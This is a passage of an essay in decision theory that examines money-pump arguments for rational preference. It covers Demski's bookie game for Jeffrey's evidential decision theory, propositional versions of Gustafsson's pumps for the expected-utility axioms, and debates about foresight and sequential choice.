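Even if every agent that violates the formula can be exploited, agents that satisfy it might be exploitable too. Demski therefore also proves that if an agent always chooses the proposition with the highest value, and its values and probabilities satisfy the formula and the laws above, then there is a way to extend its choices to money and contracts so that no bookie can exploit it.

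The extension values a prospect as the sum of the value of its proposition, the money and the expected payout of the contracts. Demski's formula for the payout needs a correction, because it uses the original probability of each contract's condition regardless of what the agent holds. If the diplomat holds "I work in Lima" and a contract on Lima, his formula values the contract at 0.2. She would then sell it for 0.5, although it is certain to pay 1. She should use probabilities given the proposition she holds, which make this contract worth 1 to her.

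With this correction, the value of any prospect is the average value of the results the tests could produce. The agent accepts only trades that maintain or raise this average. If every possible result after the trades were no better than any possible result before them, and some were strictly worse, the average would have fallen and the agent would have refused. When the agent ends with its original proposition, a similar argument applies, with the results compared test by test. This works only if every possible result has a positive probability, so that a loss in even one case lowers the average.

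Together, the proofs show that an agent's choices can be extended in a way that is safe from every bookie exactly when some probabilities and values represent its ranking of propositions. An agent with such a ranking can still be exploited if it handles money foolishly. If an agent satisfies Demski's assumptions but has cyclic preferences, it can be exploited however it handles money.

Both the probabilities and the values may be non-standard numbers. To value a proposition, Demski finds which sums of money the agent ranks below it and which above, and assigns a value in the gap. The gap may contain no sum of money, so he uses the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers and fill every such gap. His method takes the prospects in an arbitrary order, and a different order can produce quite different values. He therefore thinks it very unlikely that the values are unique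 up to a change of scale.

Bolker's theorem uses ordinary real numbers and leaves much less freedom in choosing them, but it requires an atomless algebra and a continuity condition. Demski's result requires neither. An agent that cares more about any gain in loyalty than about any amount of comfort violates continuity, but it incurs no penalty for this in Demski's game. Demski also doesn't need to assume impartiality, because any ranking that satisfies his formula is impartial. The contracts in his game serve the same purpose as the fair coins that Bolker found implicit in the impartiality axiom.

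Demski calls this the nicest justification of evidential decision theory he knows of. The game seems to support Jeffrey's axioms better than it supports his choice rule. Demski assumes from the start that a ranking of propositions shows what an agent would choose. Causal decision theorists deny this, and none of the bookie's strategies shows that they are wrong.

### An agent without a memory

The agent in the game chooses based only on the prospects in front of it. Demski says it must apparently "forget" its earlier choices, and he sees a strong case that the rules do not let it fully understand the game. An agent that noticed the pump could stop trading. Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole decision problem, so the three trades in the transitivity proof do not meet his standard.

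The same rule prevents the agent from treating an offer as evidence. This makes the proofs cleaner, since a loss can't result from new information, but the proofs therefore don't cover an agent that reasonably learns from the offers it gets.

In a comment on his own post, Demski contrasts his game with one by the economist John Quiggin. Demski's bookie has to keep only the agent's current prospect on offer, while Quiggin's also has to keep every earlier offer open. Quiggin works on regret theory, in which people judge an option partly by comparing its outcome with what they could have had instead. Demski uses "regret" differently, to compare only the agent's final prospect with its starting one.

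Under Quiggin's rule, the pump for transitivity fails at the third trade, where the agent chooses from A, B, C and A minus a fee, so it has no reason to pay for A. Demski's argument that choices from larger sets must agree with preferences between pairs also fails under this rule. The agent can use different utility functions for different sets of options, as long as it uses the same function whenever the best achievable outcome is the same. Adding "A minus a fee" to a set that contains A does not improve the best outcome, so it cannot change what the agent chooses.

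Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, reach a similar conclusion about a theory in which preferences between pairs may cycle. They extend the theory to choices among more than two options and show that a person who follows it would not cycle endlessly or lose everything to a money pump. Demski's bookie needs only one fee, however, so an agent could avoid bankruptcy and still be exploitable in his sense.

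Quiggin's rule restricts the bookie, and real traders withdraw their offers. If a money-pump argument needs only a possible situation, Demski may assume a bookie who withdraws his. But the agent must then know that the offers will lapse. Otherwise, it loses only because it didn't know the rules. If it does know, it can account for this in its first choice, and the three trades are no longer enough.

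Quiggin's rule is less of a problem for strategies that exploit averaging violations. Each uses only one trade, and the agent's starting prospect is available at the time anyway, so keeping earlier offers open makes no difference. But knowing about the test could protect the agent. If the diplomat who values "Lima or Oslo" at 7 knows that the bookie will test it immediately, she can foresee that she will end up with something worse than Oslo, and refuse the trade. She would then have to explain why she cares whether anyone checks which city she will work in, when her valuation already includes everything that not knowing is worth to her.

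### Gaps in the ranking

The game assumes that an agent can compare any two propositions. The agent's choice function must return at least one prospect from any set, and if it returns two, Demski treats the agent as indifferent between them. He defends this by saying that an agent has to choose something, but acknowledges that it prevents him from using a money-pump argument for completeness. Gustafsson, by contrast, thinks completeness needs to be proved, and finds the money-pump argument for it compelling.

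Someone who has to choose between two options may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. Suppose the diplomat cannot compare Lima with Oslo. She would be willing to take either, even if Oslo cost her an extra 1. If she were indifferent, she would choose Lima as soon as Oslo cost more. Demski's assumptions about money exclude the diplomat, because they require any charge, however small, to break a tie.

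Without that assumption, letting the bookie pick would matter a great deal. He could start her with Oslo, move her to Lima, and then move her to Oslo minus 1. She is willing to make each trade, but in neither does she prefer what she receives to what she gives up. If she kept what she had whenever she lacked a preference, she would lose nothing. Unlike an indifferent agent, she would not be tempted by an added trinket, because it is not enough to give her a preference between prospects she cannot compare. Demski's proof of transitivity does not show that she is irrational.

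### How much depends on the definition of regret

Demski calls his definition of regret "a bit clunky", and small changes to it would affect his results. If regret required only that an agent do worse on average by swapping propositions than by refusing, the bookie would need to know the probability of each result to call the trade a loss. Demski sets a higher standard, which the bookie can apply without knowing any probabilities, but some bad trades don't meet it. Someone who dislikes risk may pay more for insurance than she can expect to get back, and *Weird Things About Money* describes how money flows from people like her to those who mind risk less. She doesn't regret the purchase in Demski's sense, because she may have to make a claim. His game excludes her through its assumptions about how agents value contracts, without needing a bookie to exploit her.

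Demski would have found it more natural to compare the agent with agents that have different preferences. An agent would then be irrational if other preferences would have gotten it a better result by its own standards. But a bookie could give 1,000 to anyone who preferred Lima to Oslo, and everyone with the opposite preference would count as irrational. Another bookie could do the reverse, so any preferences could count as irrational. Comparing the agent's final prospect with its starting one avoids this, because an agent doesn't count as irrational just for missing a reward that a bookie gave to others.

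In a later post, *Complete Class*, Demski looks for a foundation that does not rely on an exploiter. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, is roughly that if no other policy does at least as well as yours in every situation and better in some, your policy maximises expected value for some probabilities. Demski suggests that one could use the theorem to show an agent that it is irrational by helping it instead of exploiting it. If an agent violated the theorem's conditions, an adviser could offer it a better policy, and the agent would have no reason to refuse.

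## Which von Neumann–Morgenstern exploitation arguments carry over

Demski's bookie trades in propositions, but most money-pump arguments concern lotteries. Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend the four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The pump for transitivity works for propositions if the agent can return to where it started and learns nothing from the offers. The pumps for the other three axioms need more changes. The one for independence needs the most, because that axiom concerns mixtures of lotteries and Jeffrey's algebra contains no mixtures.

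### The pump for independence

Let ApC be the lottery that gives A with chance p and C otherwise. Under the weakest form of independence that Gustafsson discusses, an agent that prefers A to B must not prefer BpC to ApC. The two lotteries differ only if an event with chance p occurs, and in that case ApC gives the outcome the agent prefers.

Suppose an agent violates this rule and has BpC. An exploiter offers to leave it alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the event that yields B occurs, the exploiter will offer A in exchange for B. The agent knows this in advance and prefers A to B, so it foresees that it would accept the exchange and that refusing to pay would therefore give it ApC. It prefers BpC minus the fee to ApC, so it pays. But it could have kept BpC for free by refusing both offers. The same event settles the lottery whether or not the agent pays, so paying leaves it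 worse off by the fee whether or not the event occurs.

### Odds that come from beliefs

The closest thing to a mixture in Jeffrey's algebra is a disjunction. Like a lottery, "A or C" leaves open which of the two is true, but no one can set the chance of A, because the odds depend on what the agent already believes.

Suppose an archivist has applied for two jobs and will get at most one of them.

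| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| A: she works at the museum | 0.1 | 6 |
| B: she works at the library | 0.4 | 5 |
| C: she has no job | 0.5 | 0 |

She prefers A to B. But V(A or C) = (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.6 = 1, while V(B or C) = (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 0) / 0.9, or about 2.2, so she prefers "B or C" to "A or C". Independence forbids this pattern for lotteries, but her preferences are sensible. Learning "A or C" would rule out the library job, while learning "B or C" would rule out only the museum job, which was always a long shot.

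After the museum has turned her down, she holds "B or C", and a fixer with friends at the museum tries the pump on her. He asks for a fee of 0.5 to leave her alone. If she refuses and the library hires her, he will offer to move her to the museum. He reasons that she would accept the move, so refusing to pay amounts to "A or C", which is worth only 1, and that she will pay to avoid it.

| What she does | Probability of a job | Value of the job | Desirability |
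|---|---|---|---|
| pays the fixer | 4/9 | 5 | 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 |
| refuses, and would stay at the library | 4/9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| refuses, and would move to the museum | 4/9 | 6 | 2.7 |

She refuses to pay, and if the library hires her, she moves to the museum. The fixer gets nothing.

He wrongly assumed that exchanging B for A would leave the probability of C unchanged, as it would in a lottery. But C has a probability of 5/9 given "B or C" and 5/6 given "A or C". Her plan does end in either A or C, but "A or C" was worth only 1 when the fixer's help was not one of the ways of reaching the museum.

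He might do better by charging for each step. Suppose instead that the library has turned her down, so she holds "A or C". He charges her 1 to exchange this for "B or C", and another 0.5 to move her to the museum if the library then hires her. She ends with A, having paid 1.5, or with C, having paid 1. This isn't a pump, even though she has paid to end with one of the outcomes she started with, because the payments have raised her probability of a job from 1/6 to 4/9. The deal is worth 4/9 × 4.5 + 5/9 × (−1), or about 1.4, and her original "A or C" was worth 1.

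### Equal probabilities and impartiality

The comparison works as it does for lotteries if A and B are equally probable. If both have probability p, and C has probability r, then

V(A or C) − V(B or C) = p × (V(A) − V(B)) / (p + r).

The right-hand side is positive exactly when V(A) is greater than V(B). If the archivist gave each job a probability of 0.25, "A or C" would be worth 2 and "B or C" about 1.7.

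Even with her original probabilities, we can find a part of B that is as probable as A. Suppose she doesn't care how two tosses of a fair coin land. "She works at the library and both tosses land heads" then has a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 and a desirability of 5. The disjunction of this proposition with C has a desirability of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.8, which is less than the desirability of 1 for "A or C". An atomless algebra always allows such splits, although they need not involve coins.

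The standard pump works against an agent that regards A and B as equally probable and prefers A to B, but prefers "B or C" to "A or C". However, such an agent has no V, and the exploiter has to know that the agent regards A and B as equally probable.

The impartiality axiom is meant to supply this knowledge. Suppose an agent ranks A and B equally, and also ranks "A or C" and "B or C" equally for some C that is better or worse than A and B. The axiom then requires the agent to be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for any other D. This closely resembles a stronger version of independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between A and B to be indifferent between ApC and BpC.

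An exploiter could try to pump an agent that violates impartiality by preferring "A or D" to "B or D". The agent holds "A or D", and he asks for a small fee to leave it alone. If the agent refuses and D turns out false, he will offer B and a trinket for A, which it would accept. Refusing seems to amount to taking "B or D" with a trinket attached to B, so the agent pays. But it could object, as the archivist could, that exchanging A for B would not give it the odds it associates with "B or D". The exploiter can reply that the agent's indifference involving C showed that A and B were equally probable. That reply assumes impartiality, the axiom he wants to prove, so he needs another measure of the agent's probabilities, such as the prices it puts on Demski's contracts.

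Gustafsson's argument for stronger versions of independence runs into the same trouble. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. Some A⁻, which is A minus a tiny fee, is still better than B. A⁻pC is worse than ApC and therefore worse than BpC, so the agent is open to the original pump. The claim that A⁻pC is worse than ApC relies on the dominance principle that making one prize worse makes the whole lottery worse.

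Disjunctions don't obey that principle, because "A and I pay a fee" is more specific than A and so normally less probable. For the archivist, "museum or library" is worth (0.1 × 6 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.5 = 5.2. Suppose she thinks that, given the library job, there is a one in ten chance she will pay a fee of 0.1. Then "museum, or library with the fee paid" is worth (0.1 × 6 + 0.04 × 4.9) / 0.14, or about 5.7. Adding the fee to the less attractive job improves the disjunction because that job now makes up a smaller share of its probability.

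### Putting the chances into the proposition

An exploiter can avoid these shifts in the odds by using propositions that specify the odds. *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2015) extends Jeffrey's theory to include such propositions. Each possible world in the extended theory has two parts, one that settles the ordinary facts and one that settles the objective chances. The algebra therefore contains propositions such as "the archivist has a 0.5 chance of the museum job and a 0.5 chance of no job". A mixture of two such propositions is the proposition whose chances are the weighted averages of theirs, so independence can be stated for them just as for lotteries.

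The desirability of these propositions depends on two principles, one about belief and one about desire. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, if you know that the chance of rain is 0.3 and have no better information, such as a reliable oracle's report, you should give rain a probability of 0.3. Under what Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, once you know whether something happened, it should not matter to you how likely it was.

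Let L be the proposition that A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which will be true, have chances α₁, α₂ and so on. Jeffrey's formula gives

V(L) = V(A₁ and L)·P(A₁ given L) + V(A₂ and L)·P(A₂ given L) + …

By Chance Neutrality, V(A₁ and L) = V(A₁), and by the Principal Principle, P(A₁ given L) = α₁. The same goes for the other terms, so

V(L) = α₁·V(A₁) + α₂·V(A₂) + …

This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula, which implies independence. An even chance of the museum job or no job is worth 3 to the archivist, and an even chance of the library job or no job is worth 2.5. Her earlier beliefs about who would hire her no longer matter.

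The Principal Principle is the less controversial assumption. Suppose one lottery has a 0.3 chance of paying $100 and another has a 0.2 chance. Someone who wants the money and knows these chances, but has credence 0.2 that the first would pay and 0.3 that the second would, will choose the worse lottery. Stefánsson and Bradley count this as a failure of practical rationality. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley derives a version of the Principal Principle from some weak conditions on choice and the rule that, between two acts with the same two possible outcomes, one should choose the act that gives the preferred outcome the higher chance.

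Stefánsson and Bradley reject Chance Neutrality. One of their examples is a climber who doesn't want to die but would value a climb less if it carried no danger. Another is Bob, whose father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. Bob prefers losing the toss to never having had a chance, though he ends up without the watch either way.

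A defender of Chance Neutrality could say that chances matter to the climber only as a means to excitement, and to Bob only as a means to fair treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the climber would value a simulated climb less even if it were just as exciting, and that having a chance at the watch is part of what fair treatment means to Bob. Redescribing Bob's outcomes as "no watch, treated fairly" and "no watch, treated unfairly" would not remove chances from what he cares about, because the two outcomes differ only in whether he had a chance.

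Their other argument is that the formula is too restrictive. It allows an agent to avoid risks with money only if each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. Suppose that, however rich she is, she turns down an even bet to win $11 or lose $10. The eleventh dollar she could gain must then be worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the tenth dollar she could lose. She would also turn down the bet if she were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by another factor of 10/11, and so on. By the 200th dollar, it has fallen to at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39 per cent, of its starting value. The economist Matthew Rabin has shown that such declines lead to absurd results. If she turns down an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large.

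Someone who cares about chances can refuse the small bets and accept the huge one without violating independence. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that she may value chances for their own sake while valuing the chances of different goods independently of each other. But an exploiter can't easily do without Chance Neutrality. Once the event in his pump has occurred, the agent holds B after having had a chance p of getting it. He has to know that she would give this up for A with the same history, and he can't infer that from a preference for A over B with no such history.

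### Allais preferences

The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known preferences that conflict with independence. In the version in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), someone draws one of a hundred tickets at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
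| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. But L1 and L2 differ only on tickets 1 to 34, where they match L3 and L4 respectively. If tickets 35 to 100 make no difference to the comparison, anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should prefer L4 to L3.

Gustafsson has a pump for such preferences. The agent starts with a gamble on a fair coin that gives L4 on heads and L1 on tails. The exploiter offers to leave the agent alone for one small fee. If the agent refuses, he will wait for the toss and then offer to swap L4 for L3, or L1 for L2, for two fees. The agent would accept either swap. But a gamble that gives L3 on heads and L2 on tails has the same overall chances as the original, with a 16.5 per cent chance of £2,500, a 50 per cent chance of £2,400 and a 33.5 per cent chance of nothing. Before the toss, the agent can foresee paying two fees without improving its chances,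 so it pays one fee to prevent this. It could have kept the original gamble for free by refusing every offer.

Bradley and Stefánsson think Allais preferences can be reasonable, because what could have happened affects how good an outcome is. Getting nothing is worse if you turned down a certain £2,400 than if you would probably have got nothing anyway. Jeffrey's theory cannot easily express this, because it has no propositions about what would have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore add counterfactual propositions, such as "if I had chosen L2, I would have won £2,400", and show that someone with Allais preferences can still be maximising desirability.

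Suppose that £2,500 is worth 25, £2,400 is worth 24, and getting nothing is worth 0, or −20 if the agent turned down a guaranteed £2,400. Then L1 is worth 0.33 × 25 + 0.66 × 24 + 0.01 × (−20) = 23.89 when L2 is on offer, which is less than the 24 for L2. L3 is worth 8.25 and L4 is worth 8.16. So the agent has Allais preferences, and each of these figures is an ordinary probability-weighted average.

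Charge this agent 0.04 before the toss or 0.08 after it.

| What the agent does | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 0.04 before the toss | L4: 8.12 | L1, with L2 never on offer: 24.05 | 16.085 |
| refuses, then pays 0.08 to exchange | L3: 8.17 | L2: 23.92 | 16.045 |
| refuses every offer | L4: 8.16 | L1, having turned down L2: 23.89 | 16.025 |

The agent pays 0.04, as Gustafsson predicts. The fee ensures that it will never have to turn down a certain £2,400, so by its own standards it has not paid for something it could have kept for free.

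Bradley and Stefánsson have another case that doesn't depend on feelings, so its counterfactuals can't just stand in for regret, which Jeffrey's propositions could describe without them. A hospital has one kidney for two patients who need it equally, and the one who doesn't get it dies. Most of us think this less bad if the hospital chose by a fair lottery, since the patient who died then had a chance. Ranking the lottery above simply giving the kidney to either patient doesn't violate averaging, because "the first patient gets it, but the second would have if the coin had landed the other way" is a different proposition from "the hospital simply gives it to the first".

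The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by arguing that if a coin lands heads, what would have happened on tails can't affect the value of what did happen. His argument supports the claim that only what actually happens matters, but not the claim that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails. Bradley and Stefánsson separate these two claims, neither of which implies the other, and show that expected utility theory needs both.

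### Completeness

The diplomat who cannot compare Lima with Oslo violates completeness. A bookie may try to move her from Oslo to Lima and then to Oslo minus 1. If she looks ahead, she can refuse the first trade because it might lead to a loss and can't lead to anything she prefers to Oslo. Gustafsson exploits this caution with four offers. She starts with Lima and knows all four offers in advance.

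| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lima minus 1 | offer 2 |
| 2 | Lima minus 2 | offer 3 |
| 3 | Oslo | offer 4 |
| 4 | Oslo minus 1 | Lima |

At offer 4 she could accept or refuse, since she can't compare Lima with Oslo minus 1. At offer 3 she accepts, because refusing might leave her with Oslo minus 1, which is worse than Oslo, and can't get her anything she prefers to Oslo. At offer 2 she could take Lima minus 2, or refuse and end up with Oslo. So refusing offer 1 might leave her with Lima minus 2 and can't get her anything she prefers to Lima minus 1. She therefore accepts offer 1 and pays for Lima, which she could have kept without paying by refusing all four offers.

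The argument depends on a rule of caution that Gustafsson defends as follows. If an agent refused offer 1 and then took Lima minus 2, she would have acted irrationally, because she could have had Lima minus 1. Her later choice can't be the irrational one, since she didn't prefer the alternative, so it must be her refusal of offer 1. Whether that refusal is rational can't depend on what she will do afterwards, so it is irrational even if she then chooses Oslo.

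Propositions can replace the goods here without much trouble, since "I work in Lima and have paid 1" and the other end points are mutually exclusive. But a Jeffrey-style agent has another way to evaluate a refusal. Richard Bradley represents incomplete attitudes to propositions by sets of probability and desirability functions. On the natural rule for such sets, the agent prefers one proposition to another only if every desirability function in the set gives the first a higher value. Suppose the diplomat has two desirability functions. One gives Lima 10 and Oslo 5, and the other gives Lima 5 and Oslo 10. She thinks that if she refuses offer 1, she is equally likely to end up with Lima minus 2 or with Oslo.

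| | Accept offer 1 | Refuse offer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 − 1 = 9 | (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 |
| Second function | 5 − 1 = 4 | (3 + 10) / 2 = 6.5 |

The functions rank paying and refusing differently, so the diplomat has no preference between them. She may pay, but she doesn't have to. Gustafsson considers a similar objection, from someone who is certain how she would break a later tie, and replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what the agent believes she will do. The diplomat can answer that this is a flaw in the argument, because in Jeffrey's theory the desirability of refusing depends on what she expects to happen afterwards.

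Later money pump arguments often assume completeness. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider people who would rather bet on matters where they have clear evidence. For example, someone may prefer a bet that a fair coin lands heads to a bet that alien life exists, and also prefer a bet that the coin lands tails to a bet that alien life doesn't exist.

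Suppose an agent prefers a bet on a coin landing heads to a bet on aliens existing, and a bet on tails to a bet against aliens. An exploiter will tell her whether the propositions that the coin lands heads and that aliens exist match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the bets on heads and on aliens pay the same. If they don't, the bet on aliens pays exactly when the coin lands tails. If, on learning that they don't match, she would like a bet on tails at least as much as a bet on heads, then whatever she learns, she will like the bet on aliens at least as much as the bet on heads, which reverses her current preference. If she would instead prefer heads, the same reversal affects the bets on tails and against aliens.

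The exploiter starts her with a slightly worsened bet on heads. She foresees that she would exchange this bet for the bet on aliens after hearing his news. She still prefers the bet on heads, so she pays a further fee to avoid the news and keep her bet. She could have kept it without paying the fee by listening to the news and then declining the exchange.

Elga and Gustafsson assume very little about how the agent forms her beliefs, but they assume that her preferences are complete and transitive and remain so when she gets new evidence. For agents with incomplete preferences, they refer to Gustafsson's earlier pumps. They also treat bets as Savage's acts and assume that two bets are equally good once the agent's evidence rules out every state in which they pay differently. In Jeffrey's theory, "I accept the bet on heads" and "I accept the bet on aliens" remain different propositions even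 then, and she might learn something from accepting one that she would not learn from accepting the other.

She might also value chances in themselves. Stefánsson and Bradley note that preferences like hers are compatible with maximising desirability if she does, and if she values each further increase in a chance less than the one before. Winning $100 at a known even chance is then a different outcome from winning $100 at an unknown chance, so the two bets no longer have the same possible outcomes.

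### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. She violates continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B.

Gustafsson gives an agent a lottery that almost certainly yields two bars but otherwise kills her. She would pay a fixed fee to get the two bars for certain, however small the risk of death. In his reverse case, an agent pays a fixed fee for a tiny chance of something vastly better. In both cases, the exploiter collects a fixed fee for changing the probabilities by as little as he likes.

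She pays for something she would almost certainly have got for free, but without paying she might have died. Gustafsson therefore has to add a principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small change in the chances. He concedes that the result is only "almost" a money-pump argument. He also mentions a rule that ranks lotteries by the chance of the worst outcome and breaks ties by the chance of the next-worst. This rule satisfies every axiom except continuity, and no series of trades can lead someone who follows it to a sure loss. Armstrong's result in *Money pumping* likewise doesn't need continuity, since an agent that satisfies the other axioms is safe from his pumps.

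Making the fee smaller doesn't help. If she treats money and risk in proportion, paying £1 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death shows only that avoiding death is worth at least £1 million to her, and paying £1 to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk shows only that it is worth at least £1 billion. Any finite series of such payments is consistent with continuity, because she could place a very large but finite value on her life. An exploiter would have to test ever smaller risks without end to show that she violates continuity.

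The argument is much the same for propositions. The exploiter replaces the lotteries with "I have two bars or I die in way 1", "I have two bars or I die in way 2" and so on, where each way of dying is less probable than the last. If she ranks none of these above one candy bar, she violates continuity. He can charge her to exchange any of them for two bars, but she doesn't regret the exchange in Demski's sense, because it rules out a death she considers worse than having two bars minus the fee.

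The table compares the axioms, with impartiality included as a relative of independence.

| Axiom | Standard pump | Propositional version | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | trades around a cycle, with a fee at the end | the same trades between end points | the agent doesn't care how it got A back |
| Independence | a fee to avoid a later exchange of B for A within a lottery | the same exchange within "B or C", or within a proposition about chances | A and B are equally probable; or the Principal Principle and Chance Neutrality hold |
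| Impartiality | an exchange of equally good prizes within a lottery | an exchange of A for B within "A or D" | the exploiter can measure probabilities without using the axiom |
| Completeness | a fee to avoid a series that might end in a worse version of what the agent has | the same series, with end points that exclude one another | the agent is cautious however likely it thinks each later choice is |
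| Continuity | a fixed fee for an ever smaller change in the chances | a fixed fee to exclude ever less probable propositions | paying such a fee is irrational even without a sure loss |

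## Plans and foresight in a sequence of choices

A woman prefers a clock to her vase, a lamp to the clock, and the vase to the lamp. Like the agent with the three contracts, she can escape the simple pump if she knows a dealer's offers in advance. She trades the vase for the clock and then stops trading.

Foresight can also protect people whose preferences change over time. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, supposes that you would pay 10 cents today to change your order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, and that you know you will pay another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. You might wisely leave the order alone. Arntzenius still finds something deeply worrying in desires that reverse predictably, and he says the same about intransitive preferences. Turning this worry into a money pump requires a sequence of offers in which the agent loses money despite looking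 ahead.

### A dealer who comes back

The woman's defence works because the dealer goes away when she refuses. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) describes a more persistent exploiter. Suppose the dealer will visit three times, each time offering her the next object in the circle in exchange for the one she has and a small fee. If she refuses, he will repeat the offer on his next visit. She knows all this beforehand, and the fees are too small to change any of her preferences.

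She can decide what to do by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then reasoning back to the present. On the last visit she will trade whatever she has, because she prefers the next object and no more offers will follow. She can then predict where each earlier answer would lead.

| Visit | What she has | Where trading leads | Where refusing leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | clock | vase, with three fees paid | lamp, with two fees paid |
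| second | vase | lamp, with two fees paid | clock, with one fee paid |
| first | vase | vase, with three fees paid | lamp, with two fees paid |

In every row she prefers the result of trading, so she trades on all three visits. She ends up with her vase and has paid three fees, though she could have kept it without paying by refusing three times. Refusing only on the first visit wouldn't help, since she would then trade twice and end up with the lamp.

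This reasoning requires her to trust herself to choose rationally at every point in the tree, even at points she could reach only by mistake. For example, she still has the vase on the second visit only if she refused the first trade, and backward induction counts that refusal as a mistake. Rabinowicz had claimed that she could have no evidence of such mistakes before her final choice, but Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this is wrong. Rabinowicz answers that in such a short pump, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could dismiss an earlier mistake as an isolated one. Dougherty replies that not every agent is so firmly committed. If she had refused twice, she might reasonably conclude that she was disposed to choose irrationally, and then she couldn't predict her third answer.

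Rabinowicz has another sequence that requires less trust. The dealer goes round the circle the other way, offering the lamp for the vase, the clock for the lamp and the vase for the clock. He pays her a little for each trade, but not enough to make up for getting something she likes less, and he leaves as soon as she refuses. Reasoning backwards, she refuses the first offer, though accepting all three would have got her the vase back with a profit. For this result, she needs to trust her own rationality only as long as she has no evidence against it. She passes up a sure gain instead of accepting a sure loss, but Rabinowicz suggests this is just as bad.

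### Trades that look good whatever comes next

Dougherty's own pump doesn't need backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus a little money, a pint of chocolate to one of strawberry, and a pint of vanilla to one of chocolate. A seller will offer her strawberry for vanilla plus a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He will make all three offers whatever she answers.

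Suppose she is going to accept the last two offers. If she refuses the first, she will end with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. If she accepts it, she will end with one pint of each flavour and less money. She prefers to accept, since she would be trading a pint of vanilla and a little money for a pint of strawberry. For the same reason, she prefers to accept the first offer whatever she does about the other two, and for similar reasons she prefers to accept each of the others. So she accepts all three, and ends with the ice cream she started with and less money.

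The argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences form a circle when she has a single pint but not when she has two or more. Dougherty finds such preferences just as irrational and regrets that he can't extend his argument to them. The restriction matters more for propositions, because the value of one often depends on which others are true. The employee who hoped for a promotion and a transfer, for example, valued the promotion much more if the transfer came with it.

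Jones's answers must also not affect one another. If accepting the first offer would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she should compare accepting every offer with refusing every offer. She would then refuse, because that leaves her with the same ice cream and more money.

Under evidential decision theory, a weaker connection between her answers is enough to protect her. If she is nearly certain that she will treat all three offers alike, "I accept the first offer" is almost the same news as "I accept all three", even though her first answer has no effect on the others, so she refuses. Dougherty's argument works against her only if she regards her answers as independent. He gets causal independence by assuming that her choices don't change her preferences and that she chooses only on the basis of those preferences. If she follows evidential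 decision theory, she must also believe these assumptions firmly enough that refusing the first offer wouldn't make her expect to refuse the others.

### Choosing a whole series at once

In all these pumps the agent answers one offer at a time. Rabinowicz calls such an agent disunified. If the vase owner chose among whole series of answers, she would see that refusing every offer is better than accepting every offer, and the dealer couldn't collect his three fees. Rabinowicz concludes that a money pump supports only the conditional advice to avoid cyclic preferences if you will make your decisions separately. Most people can't commit themselves far into the future, so the advice is still useful.

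The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks the example of the persistent dealer shows even less. On the first visit, the woman can't choose to refuse all three offers. She can only answer the first and predict how she will answer the others. She therefore never chooses an option worse than another available to her. Levi compares her fees to a tax on her preferences, and rationality doesn't require people to adopt whatever preferences would lower their taxes.

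Rabinowicz responds by supposing that she could decide on the whole series of offers in advance but never does. She then has the option of refusing every offer. Levi answers that ignoring an available option is enough to make her irrational. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since almost every option has more detailed versions that we never consider. He seems right. But her loss still depends on both her cyclic preferences and her habit of deciding on each offer separately, and the pump alone doesn't show which is at fault.

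In 2013, Gustafsson proposed an argument that needs no series of offers. The woman chooses once from the vase, the clock and the lamp, and whichever she takes, there is another she prefers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that her preferences between pairs need not determine what she prefers when all three are available. Maurice could happily choose Rome from all three of his options, since he thought it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Levy thinks the same can be true even of someone with a genuine cycle, which no finer description of the outcomes would remove. Her choice from all three might satisfy her while her preferences remained irrational. In Rabinowicz's terms, such a cycle is benign, whereas a vicious cycle leaves nothing worth choosing. The persistent dealer can exploit either kind, because at each visit the woman chooses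 between only two end points.

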